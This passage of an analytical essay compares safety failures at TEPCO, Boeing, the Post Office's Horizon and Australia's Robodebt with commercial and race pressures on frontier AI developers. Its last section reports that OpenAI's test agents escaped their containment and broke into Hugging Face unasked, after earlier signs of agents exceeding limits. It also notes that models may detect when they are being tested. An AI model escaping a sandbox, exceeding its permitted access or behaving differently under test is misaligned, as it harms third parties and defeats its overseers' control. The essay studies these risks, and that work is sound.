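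TEPCO's own inquiry had argued that nobody could have expected such a tsunami, but the company changed its position in October 2012. Its reform task force admitted that TEPCO had feared that new measures against severe accidents would lead to demands to shut its plants until the work was complete. TEPCO had also worried about lawsuits and local opposition. Another shutdown would have been especially unwelcome because an earthquake in 2007 had stopped all seven reactors at its largest plant, and the company had been losing money.

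This admission is the most direct evidence of motive in any of the three cases because it came from the organisation itself. It deserves some caution, though, because the state had just taken control of TEPCO, and new leaders who hoped to restart reactors had good reason to criticise their predecessors. The statement also described attitudes across the company rather than Muto's thinking in 2008.

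Japanese courts have been more lenient with the executives. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted Muto and two others of criminal negligence. It reasoned that only stopping the reactors would have prevented the accident, and that the 2002 forecast was too uncertain to require this. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and his former superior, Ichiro Takekuro; the third defendant had died. That June the Tokyo High Court overturned a judgment ordering four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, because it did not think they could have foreseen the tsunami with enough certainty.

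This reasoning is a poor rule for running a reactor, even though a court should require strong evidence before it convicts someone. It raises the standard of proof because stopping is expensive, and gives too little weight to the cost of a meltdown. The government now puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen. If a tsunami with a 6% chance over 30 years would cause an accident on that scale, the expected loss is about 1.2 trillion yen, many times the price of the wall. Even if the scientists had overstated the danger tenfold, the wall would probably have been worth building.

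TEPCO also had options short of shutting down, such as making key rooms watertight or putting spare generators on higher ground. Farther south, the owner of the Tokai No. 2 plant raised the wall around its seawater pumps before 2011, and the plant kept enough emergency power to cool its reactor, though it faced a much lower wave. It is uncertain whether such measures would have saved Fukushima Daiichi. In 2022 the Supreme Court cleared the state of liability partly because it thought a wall built for the 2008 estimate would not have held back the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction.

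### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

The 737 MAX was Boeing's best-selling jet, as Levin noted in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (2020). It had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose pointed steeply upwards. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down, but left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in ordinary flight.

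The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion soon fell on MCAS. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft in the United States, and other countries would probably have followed. Instead, on 7 November, it issued an emergency directive that did not name MCAS but reminded pilots how to switch off the motor MCAS used to move the tail's stabiliser.

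On 3 December, FAA staff completed a risk analysis using the standard Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). It forecast about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. The public learned of the forecast a year later, at a congressional hearing. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's final report (2020) discusses the analysis under the heading "Gambling with the Public's Safety".

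The FAA and Boeing replied that the 15 crashes would occur over decades, and only if Boeing changed nothing. Pilots now knew about the problem, they said, and new software was coming. In November a Boeing executive told American Airlines pilots that the software might take about six weeks. Boeing said publicly that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies".

Rough arithmetic shows why keeping the MAX in service seemed reasonable. The FAA expected a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. If each flew for 30 years, the forecast 15 crashes would amount to about one per 10,000 aircraft-years. Airlines flew the MAX for a little over 100 aircraft-years between the Lion Air crash and the next one, so the forecast implied about a 1% chance of a second crash in that period. If the forecast had been right, waiting a few months for new software might have been defensible.

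But the MAX's actual record was far worse. The whole fleet had flown only about 150 aircraft-years before the Lion Air crash. At one crash per 150 aircraft-years, the chance of another before March was about one in two. A single crash is weak evidence for a rate, so the true risk was probably between these figures, but that range was too wide for a regulator to leave unexamined.

The estimate was low largely because it assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly to a false activation of MCAS. By December, two crews were known to have faced one, on consecutive flights of the same Lion Air aircraft. One crew survived with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and the other crashed. Under the FAA's assumption, the chance of losing at least one of two crews was about 2%, so the agency already had a reason to doubt it.

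Boeing also had a warning from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its own pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, and judged the result "catastrophic". Official guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The House committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA about this result, although no rule required it to. Several Boeing employees whose job was to represent the FAA knew of the test and did not report it either.

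The fix, first expected within six weeks, was also postponed to April 2019. On 10 March that year, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had switched off the stabiliser motor, as the directive advised, but at high speed they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American investigators thought the crew should have controlled their speed better. Even so, a safeguard that works only if frightened pilots also manage their speed well should not be assumed to succeed 99% of the time. The FAA did not clear the revised aircraft to fly until November 2020.

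In its 2020 report the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee blamed Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, its management for a lack of transparency, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing said it had learned "many hard lessons", and in 2021 it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

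### How close each regulator came to its operator

In all three cases, the regulator relied on facts from the company with the most to lose, and the company withheld or misrepresented some of them. All three companies also asked for more time. FirstEnergy's delay ended on the agreed day, and the inspection that followed found the hole. Boeing's delay kept growing, and TEPCO's engineering review was still unfinished when the tsunami arrived. A promise to fix something soon is worth much more if the system must shut down when the deadline passes.

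The regulators differed most in how far they had come to share the operator's interest, and NISA went furthest. *A manmade accident*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reported that NAIIC called NISA's relationship with TEPCO "regulatory capture", meaning that the agency had come to serve the industry it was supposed to control. NISA's parent ministry wanted nuclear power to grow, and a shutdown would have embarrassed the ministry almost as much as TEPCO.

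The FAA is a more mixed case. It had a long-standing policy of letting Boeing's employees do much of its certification work, partly because Boeing had the expertise. Barkett and colleagues argue that decades of successful collaboration led the FAA to trust Boeing instead of checking its work, and they consider the FAA the most developed example of oversight losing its independence. That is probably true of the three cases they studied, but NISA seems a stronger example. FAA engineers did object to parts of the MAX's design, including weak protection for its rudder cables, and their managers overruled them. FAA staff also produced the forecast of 15 crashes, so the agency could still see the danger for itself, but it was willing to wait for Boeing's timetable.

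Kroll and colleagues describe how this dependence worked in the MAX's certification. Boeing argued that a similar system's safety record on the KC-46, a military tanker, was enough evidence that the new one was safe. But the tanker's system compared two sensors, while the MAX's relied on one. The agency would have had a better chance of noticing the difference if it had done more of the analysis itself.

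The NRC kept the most distance from the operator. Its staff drafted the shutdown order, and its own inspectors publicly criticised the outcome within a year of the shutdown. Yet it too let the plant run. A regulator can make this mistake without being captured if it demands proof of danger before acting and gets most of its information from the operator. By 2004 the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in its 28-year history. That was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, in 1987, after inspectors found control-room staff asleep. Owners may usually comply without an order, as ten of the 12 plants did in 2001, but the agency may also have been reluctant to use its power.

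After the Ethiopian crash, many regulators had to make the same decision at once, which allows a rare comparison. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and the European Union followed on 12 March. That day the FAA said it had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The other regulators probably had less information than the FAA, but they wanted evidence that the MAX was safe before letting it fly. Some also had less to lose from grounding it. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner, and Boeing's main rival, Airbus, is European. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite data showed that the two flights that crashed had followed similar paths.

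## What happens when the protected system is software that judges people?

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide only after a second crash. An accounting or benefits system may never produce such an event, because it harms people one at a time, whenever an institution trusts its figures over their word. In Britain, the Post Office relied on faulty accounting software when it accused branch operators of theft. In Australia, the government used a faulty calculation to demand money from people who had claimed benefits. People in both countries were financially ruined, and families blame suicides on the accusations. In Britain, some people were also imprisoned.

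### How Horizon produced false shortfalls

Sub-postmasters run local post offices under contract, often inside their own shops. From 2000 the Post Office made them use Horizon, an accounting system from the computer company Fujitsu. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), Horizon recorded every transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. If the branch held less, the sub-postmaster had to pay the difference or have it deducted from future income. Horizon offered no way to dispute a figure. A sub-postmaster could only phone a helpline, and the Post Office still treated the shortfall as an undisputed debt.

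Bugs caused many of these shortfalls. In about 2000, sub-postmasters reported "phantom sales" that nobody had made. Royal Mail engineers visited one branch and saw the phantom transactions, but Fujitsu still blamed users. Seema Misra, whom the Post Office later prosecuted, said that a shortfall of about £200 appeared during her training and doubled when her trainer followed the helpline's instructions.

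Fujitsu could also add, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. An added transaction looked as if the sub-postmaster had entered it. Fujitsu kept a record of every keystroke, which was the best evidence of what had happened in a branch. But the Post Office's contract limited how many of these records it could request each year, and its staff objected to the cost when Misra's lawyers asked for them.

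The Post Office brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on evidence from Horizon. About 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*.

Josephine Hamilton's case shows how the Post Office obtained convictions without proving that any money was missing. Horizon showed a shortfall of about £36,000 at her branch, and the Post Office charged her with theft even though its investigator had reported no evidence of theft. The Post Office agreed to drop the charge if she admitted false accounting, repaid the money and did not blame Horizon. She pleaded guilty to 14 counts.

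### Why the Post Office kept defending Horizon

In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a bug that had made the accounts of about 40 branches differ from the Post Office's own. Nobody had told the branches. A note for the meeting set out three options. Fujitsu could alter the branches' figures, which might raise questions about tampering. The Post Office could collect or refund the differences in the usual way, which might reveal that Horizon could lose data. Or the Post Office could write off the loss, although some sub-postmasters might be owed money. The note also warned that the bug could affect court cases and give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". The first option shows that at least some Post Office staff had reason to know by then that Fujitsu could change branch accounts.

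That July, someone working on the prosecution of Rubina Shaheen, another sub-postmaster, wrote that it was "absolutely vital that we win", because a defeat could "bring the whole of the Royal Mail system down". In August Rod Ismay, a senior accounting manager, wrote that Horizon was robust and that an independent review would serve only to reassure others. But he warned that if people thought the Post Office doubted its own system, "all criminal prosecutions would have to be stayed", and the Court of Appeal might question past convictions. The Post Office did not appoint outside investigators until July 2012.

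A year later Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, told it that a Fujitsu engineer had vouched for Horizon in witness statements without mentioning at least two bugs he knew about. Clarke said the Post Office had therefore breached its duty to give defendants evidence that might help them. On his advice, staff began a weekly call to gather every known Horizon problem in one place. Within weeks Clarke heard that someone had ordered staff to destroy minutes from one of the calls. He warned that such a decision could amount to a conspiracy to pervert the course of justice.

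The Post Office stopped bringing these prosecutions but continued to defend Horizon in court. More than 500 sub-postmasters sued in the High Court, and in December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled against the Post Office in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019). He found 25 bugs that could have affected branch accounts, 22 of which had a lasting effect on them. He said the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it, having decided that the other three had not depended on Horizon.

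The Court of Appeal made no finding on whether individual prosecutors sincerely believed in Horizon. Williams went further in the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report, published in July 2025, concluding that a number of employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original system could produce false losses. Paula Vennells, a former chief executive, had told the inquiry that she made mistakes and was "too trusting", but had no sense of any conspiracy, according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. Williams left the question of blame to his final report, which was still unpublished at the end of November 2026. By then the police were focusing on 15 suspects, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, but prosecutors had not yet decided whether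 to charge anyone.

The first volume is mainly about the harm to sub-postmasters and their families. About 10,000 people were eligible for redress when Williams wrote it. Families attributed 13 suicides to Horizon. Williams had no medical evidence to establish the cause, but considered the link a real possibility. At least 59 other people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it.

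The Post Office's chair apologised "unreservedly" when the volume appeared. By then, just over £1 billion had been paid to more than 7,300 claimants, according to The Independent's *Police identify seven suspects in Post Office Horizon scandal inquiry*. The Post Office says it is committed to fair and swift payment, but Hyde (2026) argues in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* that the Post Office's approach has made the process slow and adversarial.

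### Robodebt and the arithmetic of averaging

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. The amount a person could receive depended on what they earned each fortnight. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department took a person's earnings for a whole year from tax records, divided them by 26, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they had not under-reported. If they could not, the department demanded money back.

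Suppose a woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights and then works for 13, earning A$2,000 a fortnight. While unemployed, she truthfully reports no income and receives A$500 a fortnight. For simplicity, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income, her benefit would have been A$450 a fortnight lower, so the department concludes that she owes 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, when she actually owes nothing. Someone who had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it would get the same demand.

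Averaging income gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits earn very different amounts from one fortnight to the next. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about the method in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that". The scheme also reached back to 2010–11, so people might have to find pay records several years old.

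The Robodebt scheme unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people, according to Jones's *Fearful and forceless*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The later Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*).

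### Legal advice that officials had and did not use

In 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received legal advice that the proposed averaging was unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *'She failed to act'*. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging or the need to change the law.

By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting public criticism, and in January 2017 the department paused it to improve it. The pause was a good opportunity to settle whether averaging was lawful. In February Colleen Taylor, who worked for the benefits agency, emailed Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, alleging that the agency was in effect stealing from its customers. Campbell passed the complaint to the relevant staff. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government,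 concluded that the scheme complied with the law. Averaging resumed in August. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

Tribunals repeatedly ruled against averaging in individual cases, but the department kept applying it to everyone else. The government stopped using it only in late 2019, after a case had reached the Federal Court and its own Solicitor-General had advised that aspects of the method were unlawful. The government later cancelled the debts and repaid the money.

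In July 2023 the Royal Commission found that Campbell "did nothing of substance" when she learned of information showing that averaging was illegal. She had called the omissions from the 2015 proposal an oversight, but the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, concluded that Campbell knew the proposal was misleading and kept quiet because the promised savings depended on averaging. In 2024 a separate inquiry found that 12 officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. The Conversation's *Two former federal departmental heads breached public service code 25 times* reports that Campbell had committed 12 of the breaches and her successor, Renée Leon, 13. Leon insisted that she had acted with integrity.

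The National Anti-Corruption Commission asked a narrower question, whether six people had acted corruptly. In March 2026 it found corrupt conduct by Wilson and by Mark Withnell, a Human Services manager who misled officials preparing the 2015 proposal. It said there was too little admissible evidence to prosecute either. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorised work on the proposal and later became prime minister.

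### Scattered harm and the rising cost of admitting it

Both institutions could have acted without switching anything off. Post offices still used a version of Horizon in 2025. The Post Office needed only to stop treating Horizon's figures as proof of a loss, and Human Services could have stopped treating an average as proof of income. Ending false debts would not have deprived the public of anything it needed, as closing a reactor might. Some shortfalls were real and some people on benefits under-reported their income, so both institutions had good reason to look for missing money. They should have done so by checking each case, but they largely left that to the accused.

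An institution can easily disbelieve people who complain one at a time. Suppose that in a year 20 of 10,000 sub-postmasters steal, and software creates false shortfalls in 20 other branches. Half of the 40 sub-postmasters with shortfalls are then innocent, even though the software is right about 99.8% of branches and it would seem reasonable to call it robust. Only someone who sees all 40 cases together can discover this, and the Post Office made such comparisons harder. In November 2010 one of its legal staff decided not to tell another defendant's solicitors about Misra's case. "They can find that out for themselves", he wrote. An AI chatbot talks to each user separately, so any harm it does could be similarly scattered.

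Air crashes bring in outside investigators, but nobody was required to investigate when a sub-postmaster went bankrupt. In Britain, it took a campaign that began in 2009, and then a lawsuit combining hundreds of claims, to get a court to examine the software itself. The Australian tribunals show why separate rulings were not enough, since each win freed one person from a debt but left the method in use.

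The Post Office also gained from false results, taking about £36 million from sub-postmasters for shortfalls that did not exist, according to evidence in Personnel Today's *Post Office scandal police probe to draw in employees, lawyers*. A reactor accident harms its operator at once, but the sub-postmasters' losses appeared in the Post Office's accounts as recovered debts, so the accounts gave managers no reason to suspect an error. The gain doesn't prove greed, and the Court of Appeal was not persuaded that the Post Office prosecuted people for money.

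Each year of denial also made Horizon's faults harder to admit, because more convictions might have to be reopened. If courts convicted 1,000 people over about 14 years, they convicted roughly 70 a year. Admitting the faults after three years might have reopened about 200 convictions, and after ten years about 700. Meanwhile, each conviction made Horizon look more reliable. The Post Office won these cases partly by withholding evidence of bugs. When its board asked in January 2012 whether there was anything in the complaints, part of the answer was that the Post Office had won every prosecution that relied on Horizon.

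This differs from escalation of commitment, in which people stand by a choice because they made it themselves. A new chief executive who had never approved a prosecution would have less pride at stake but would still inherit the liability for all the convictions. Delay was financially terrible for the Post Office as a whole. By June 2025, redress had cost almost 30 times the £36 million, before legal fees. But that cost came years later and fell largely on taxpayers, so a manager who expected to have left by then had little financial reason to own up.

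These cases are less useful than those at NASA and the NRC for understanding how engineers judge the chance of a rare disaster, because the Post Office and Human Services were already harming people every month. Their main failure was refusing to believe those people. Much of the harm depended on a person deciding to prosecute or demand money, so staff could have prevented it case by case, which nobody can do once a reactor runs out of control. Some of the harm is also reversible, because courts can quash convictions and governments can return money. This may have made delay seem more tolerable than it would have with a dangerous aircraft. But a significant share of the postmasters who have died since the inquiry began never received all they were owed, according to Williams, quoted in The Post Office Project's *Inquiry Report 1* (2025).

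## Do AI developers face the same pressures?

The Post Office could have stopped treating Horizon's figures as proof of theft and still kept its branches open. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) would lose far more by stopping its main systems. Two leading developers, OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), have recently published figures showing how much they depend on their own models.

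### What a frontier developer depends on

The most obvious key system is the flagship model that customers pay for. At the end of October 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* put OpenAI's at nearly $50 billion. If Anthropic took all its models offline for a month, it would lose nearly $7 billion in sales. Two customers provide about a fifth of its revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

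Anthropic has also committed to spending $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing. About half is due by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic is in no immediate danger, because it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, but it can pay these bills only if sales keep growing or investors keep providing money.

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft $252 billion under contracts that apply "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Pausing a training or testing run for the next release therefore saves little money and delays future income, which makes these runs hard to stop too.

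Developers now also depend on the models they use internally. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimated that the company's coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision) completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That was up from 23% in March, though part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These trades were hypothetical, but a leader who halted the agents would face complaints.

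Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. At the prices customers pay, the company's own use of Claude has been worth more than its monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares, since April.

Unlike a reactor, each version of Claude helps to build the next. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops its own successor without human help. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's plans for selling shares to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. OpenAI has said that it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit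 a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

Stopping an internal model would therefore delay future products as well as current work. It would also interrupt safety work, because Anthropic uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits. This gives leaders a respectable reason to keep such a model running, much as the need for winter electricity gave the owner of Davis-Besse a reason to keep its reactor running.

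The dependence is still only partial. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). OpenAI also paused some training work after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, so a developer can evidently survive a partial stop.

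### How well the four mechanisms fit

Barkett and colleagues argue that production pressure, false assurance from prior success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight preceded the Challenger launch, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 737 MAX crashes, and that all four mechanisms now operate in AI companies. They concede that "consistency is not proof". The evidence is much better for some of these mechanisms than for others.

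The evidence is strongest for production pressure, because the companies describe it themselves. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the American public. The filing lists the risk that new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An earlier draft said that Anthropic had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research went to safety, but nobody has established what the right share would be. At OpenAI, the working time recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September.

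Barkett and colleagues go further, claiming that the burden of proof has shifted as it did at NASA, so that people who urge caution must prove their case. But they don't describe any meeting at an AI company like the Challenger teleconference. Three of the four works they cite for the claim appeared between 2014 and 2018, years before ChatGPT. The claim may well be true, but for now it rests on an analogy with NASA.

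Barkett and colleagues also rely mostly on analogy in their case for false assurance. They argue that each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. Mulloy reasoned this way before the Challenger launch, but they name no AI release that a company justified like this. There is even some evidence against their claim in the draft of Anthropic's filing, where the company warns investors that models may notice when they are being tested and calls this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". However, lawyers vet such documents, and a manager may think differently just before a release.

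Kroll and colleagues have a more basic objection to relying on tests. A benchmark, which is a standard set of test problems, measures a model by itself, while the harm depends on how people use it. They cite a model used to choose which patients should get extra care, with the cost of a patient's treatment as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, although its developers had been concerned about bias. Such a model could make this error even if it predicted costs perfectly.

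Kroll and colleagues also warn of a permanent rush and of symbolic compliance, in which people follow safety procedures as ends in themselves. Outsiders can't easily detect symbolic compliance, because a thorough safety report looks the same whether or not anyone would have acted on it. A better sign is whether bad results ever delay a release.

As evidence of structural secrecy, Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who left AI companies and criticised them in public. These cases seem to show leaders overruling concerns they had heard. Jan Leike, for example, left OpenAI in May 2024 saying that safety had come second to "shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Leike was an executive who led a safety team, so OpenAI's leaders had probably already heard his concerns and given them less weight than he wanted. This resembles Thiokol's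 managers overruling Boisjoly, whereas structural secrecy kept Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, from hearing about the seals at all.

Coding agents may create more structural secrecy than any reporting line. Infobae reports that by October, each OpenAI researcher was running agents that did the equivalent of 5.7 working days every day. No researcher can read all of that work closely, so a sign of danger in a log could go unnoticed even if nobody hid it.

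Barkett and colleagues think the erosion of independent oversight may be the most advanced of the four mechanisms. Developers write their own safety policies, test their own models against them and decide what to do about the results, as their published policies show. "Erosion" is an odd word for this, though, because most oversight of AI is too new to have eroded, whereas the FAA had decades of authority over Boeing to lose.

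The paper also suggests studying how companies revise their safety policies to tell drift from ordinary learning. A company is probably learning if its revisions follow new evidence about danger, and probably drifting if they follow a rival's progress and make the rules more permissive. Some developers have already weakened their pledges, so there are revisions to study. The method can fail, because a company can cite new evidence for a change it wanted for commercial reasons.

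### Would stopping only help a rival?

People who care about humanity's future may still choose to put it at risk. In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace gives the example of someone who must either deploy the largest model yet or call the project off. They think there is a 1% chance that this model is the one that threatens humanity, and they value humanity's future at less than ten times their own career. To them, the expected loss from deploying it is therefore less than a tenth of their career. If calling the project off would damage their career more than that, they deploy the model. Grace adds that they have even less reason to refuse if they expect someone else to deploy a similar model anyway.

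According to the race argument, this last point is a moral reason to continue, because a careful developer that stops will hand the lead to a less careful one and lose its influence over how the technology develops. Suppose two companies are competing to build a very powerful system. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if the careful company builds it first and 20% if its rival does. If each has an even chance of winning, the overall risk is 15%. If the careful company drops out, the risk rises to 20%, so on these numbers refusing to stop alone is a reasonable policy. By Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic takes roughly this position. It would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

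The calculation leaves out how other people would react. If a company worth more than a trillion dollars announced that its product was too dangerous to develop further, governments might take the danger much more seriously than they do when the same company issues a warning and carries on. Rivals would also find it harder to say that nobody else will ever stop. In the example, halting is the safer choice if it has more than a one-in-three chance of leading to rules for everyone that cut the risk to 5%. Halting could help even without new rules, because a rival with nobody to race against might take more care. If that cut the rival's risk from 20% to below 15%, it would be enough to make halting the safer choice.

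A halt could also go badly. Competitors might say that the company had stopped because it was losing, or advertise a new safety method and take its customers. Its researchers might leave to join those competitors. A government might treat the technology as a military asset and pass it to another contractor. No leading developer has tried a permanent public halt, so any estimate of its chance of success is a guess. The grounding of the 737 MAX is mildly encouraging, since the United States soon followed other countries, but those decisions were made by regulators responding to a second crash.

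The choice depends heavily on how much safer the careful company is than its rival. Suppose the rival would carry a 12% risk instead of 20%. Competing then gives an overall risk of 11%, and a halt is better if it has more than a one in seven chance of bringing about the rules. A company is badly placed to judge this difference, because staff at several developers can each believe that theirs is the responsible one, and they cannot all be right.

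The race argument is also much weaker against a short pause than against closing down. A developer that is three months ahead can stop a training run for two weeks and still be ahead. The argument does little to justify keeping a chatbot on the market while it is harming its users. Kroll and colleagues reject the framing of "existential risk" from AI partly because they think it draws attention away from the dangers of systems already in use. One can take the larger risk seriously and still accept that point. A developer can always name a rival, so one that makes the race argument should have to show how a particular delay would harm the public.

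### How AI differs from reactors and aircraft

Leaders of AI companies have fewer good reasons to ignore a warning than leaders of nuclear plants or airlines. A reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down, and grounding an airline's fleet strands passengers. But an AI company can withdraw a model in minutes and often move its customers back to an older version, so the public rarely needs the newest model to keep running.

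Withdrawing a model can still be difficult. A company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, or undo what an agent has already done. Moving to another version may not help if that version has the same fault. In its filing, Anthropic warns that models that help to build other models could pass on errors that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". It also tells investors that it may have to withdraw or retrain models "at significant expense".

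AI researchers have more bargaining power than Thiokol's engineers did, because they are scarce and can easily join a rival. In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. But they were defending him, and many had a financial stake in the company, so staff may not use this power to stop something their company is doing. Researchers may also lose this power as AI agents take over more of their work. In an OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024.

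AI leaders are also unusually open about danger. In September 2026, while OpenAI was describing how AI had sped up its research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It is hard to imagine a NASA manager saying anything similar about the shuttle in 1985. After an accident, AI leaders could hardly claim that nobody had thought of the danger.

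A general warning about AI gives a manager much less to act on than a warning about a specific model on a specific day. Companies also have a legal reason to list their risks, since investors can sue over dangers that a filing leaves out. Barkett and colleagues reasonably argue that being aware of a risk does not remove the pressures on an organisation, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

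In other ways AI developers are worse placed than the older industries. The Soviet designers, NASA and FirstEnergy all had written safety requirements, so investigators could show where each fell short. An AI developer mostly measures itself against a policy that it wrote and can rewrite. Barkett and colleagues observe that where no mature standard exists, practices that would otherwise look deviant become the standard.

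They also argue that people learn to judge frontier models mainly by building them, so expertise collects inside the companies and outsiders fall further behind each year. They do not measure this gap, but if they are right, an AI regulator would start from a weaker position than the FAA, whose own staff could at least forecast further 737 MAX crashes.

Finally, governments want their own companies to lead in AI. China published a national AI plan in 2017, and a 2024 American memorandum treated leadership in AI as a matter of national security. AI companies' shares have produced nearly three-quarters of this year's gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to The New Republic. A government deciding whether to stop a leading developer would have some of the same divided interests as the Japanese ministry that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. National security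 could also make a government more willing to intervene, since governments have good reason to want control over a model that could be used as a weapon.

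## Why did OpenAI keep its agent tests running after the first warnings?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped the closed environment meant to contain them during internal tests and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being asked to. An OpenAI team had seen agents exceeding their limits about six weeks earlier. Staff dealt with similar behaviour twice more before the break-in, and the tests continued both times. This incident offers more direct evidence than comparisons with NASA or Boeing because OpenAI later published a dated account of what its staff noticed and did.

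The tests measured how well models could hack, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion.

### Six weeks of warnings

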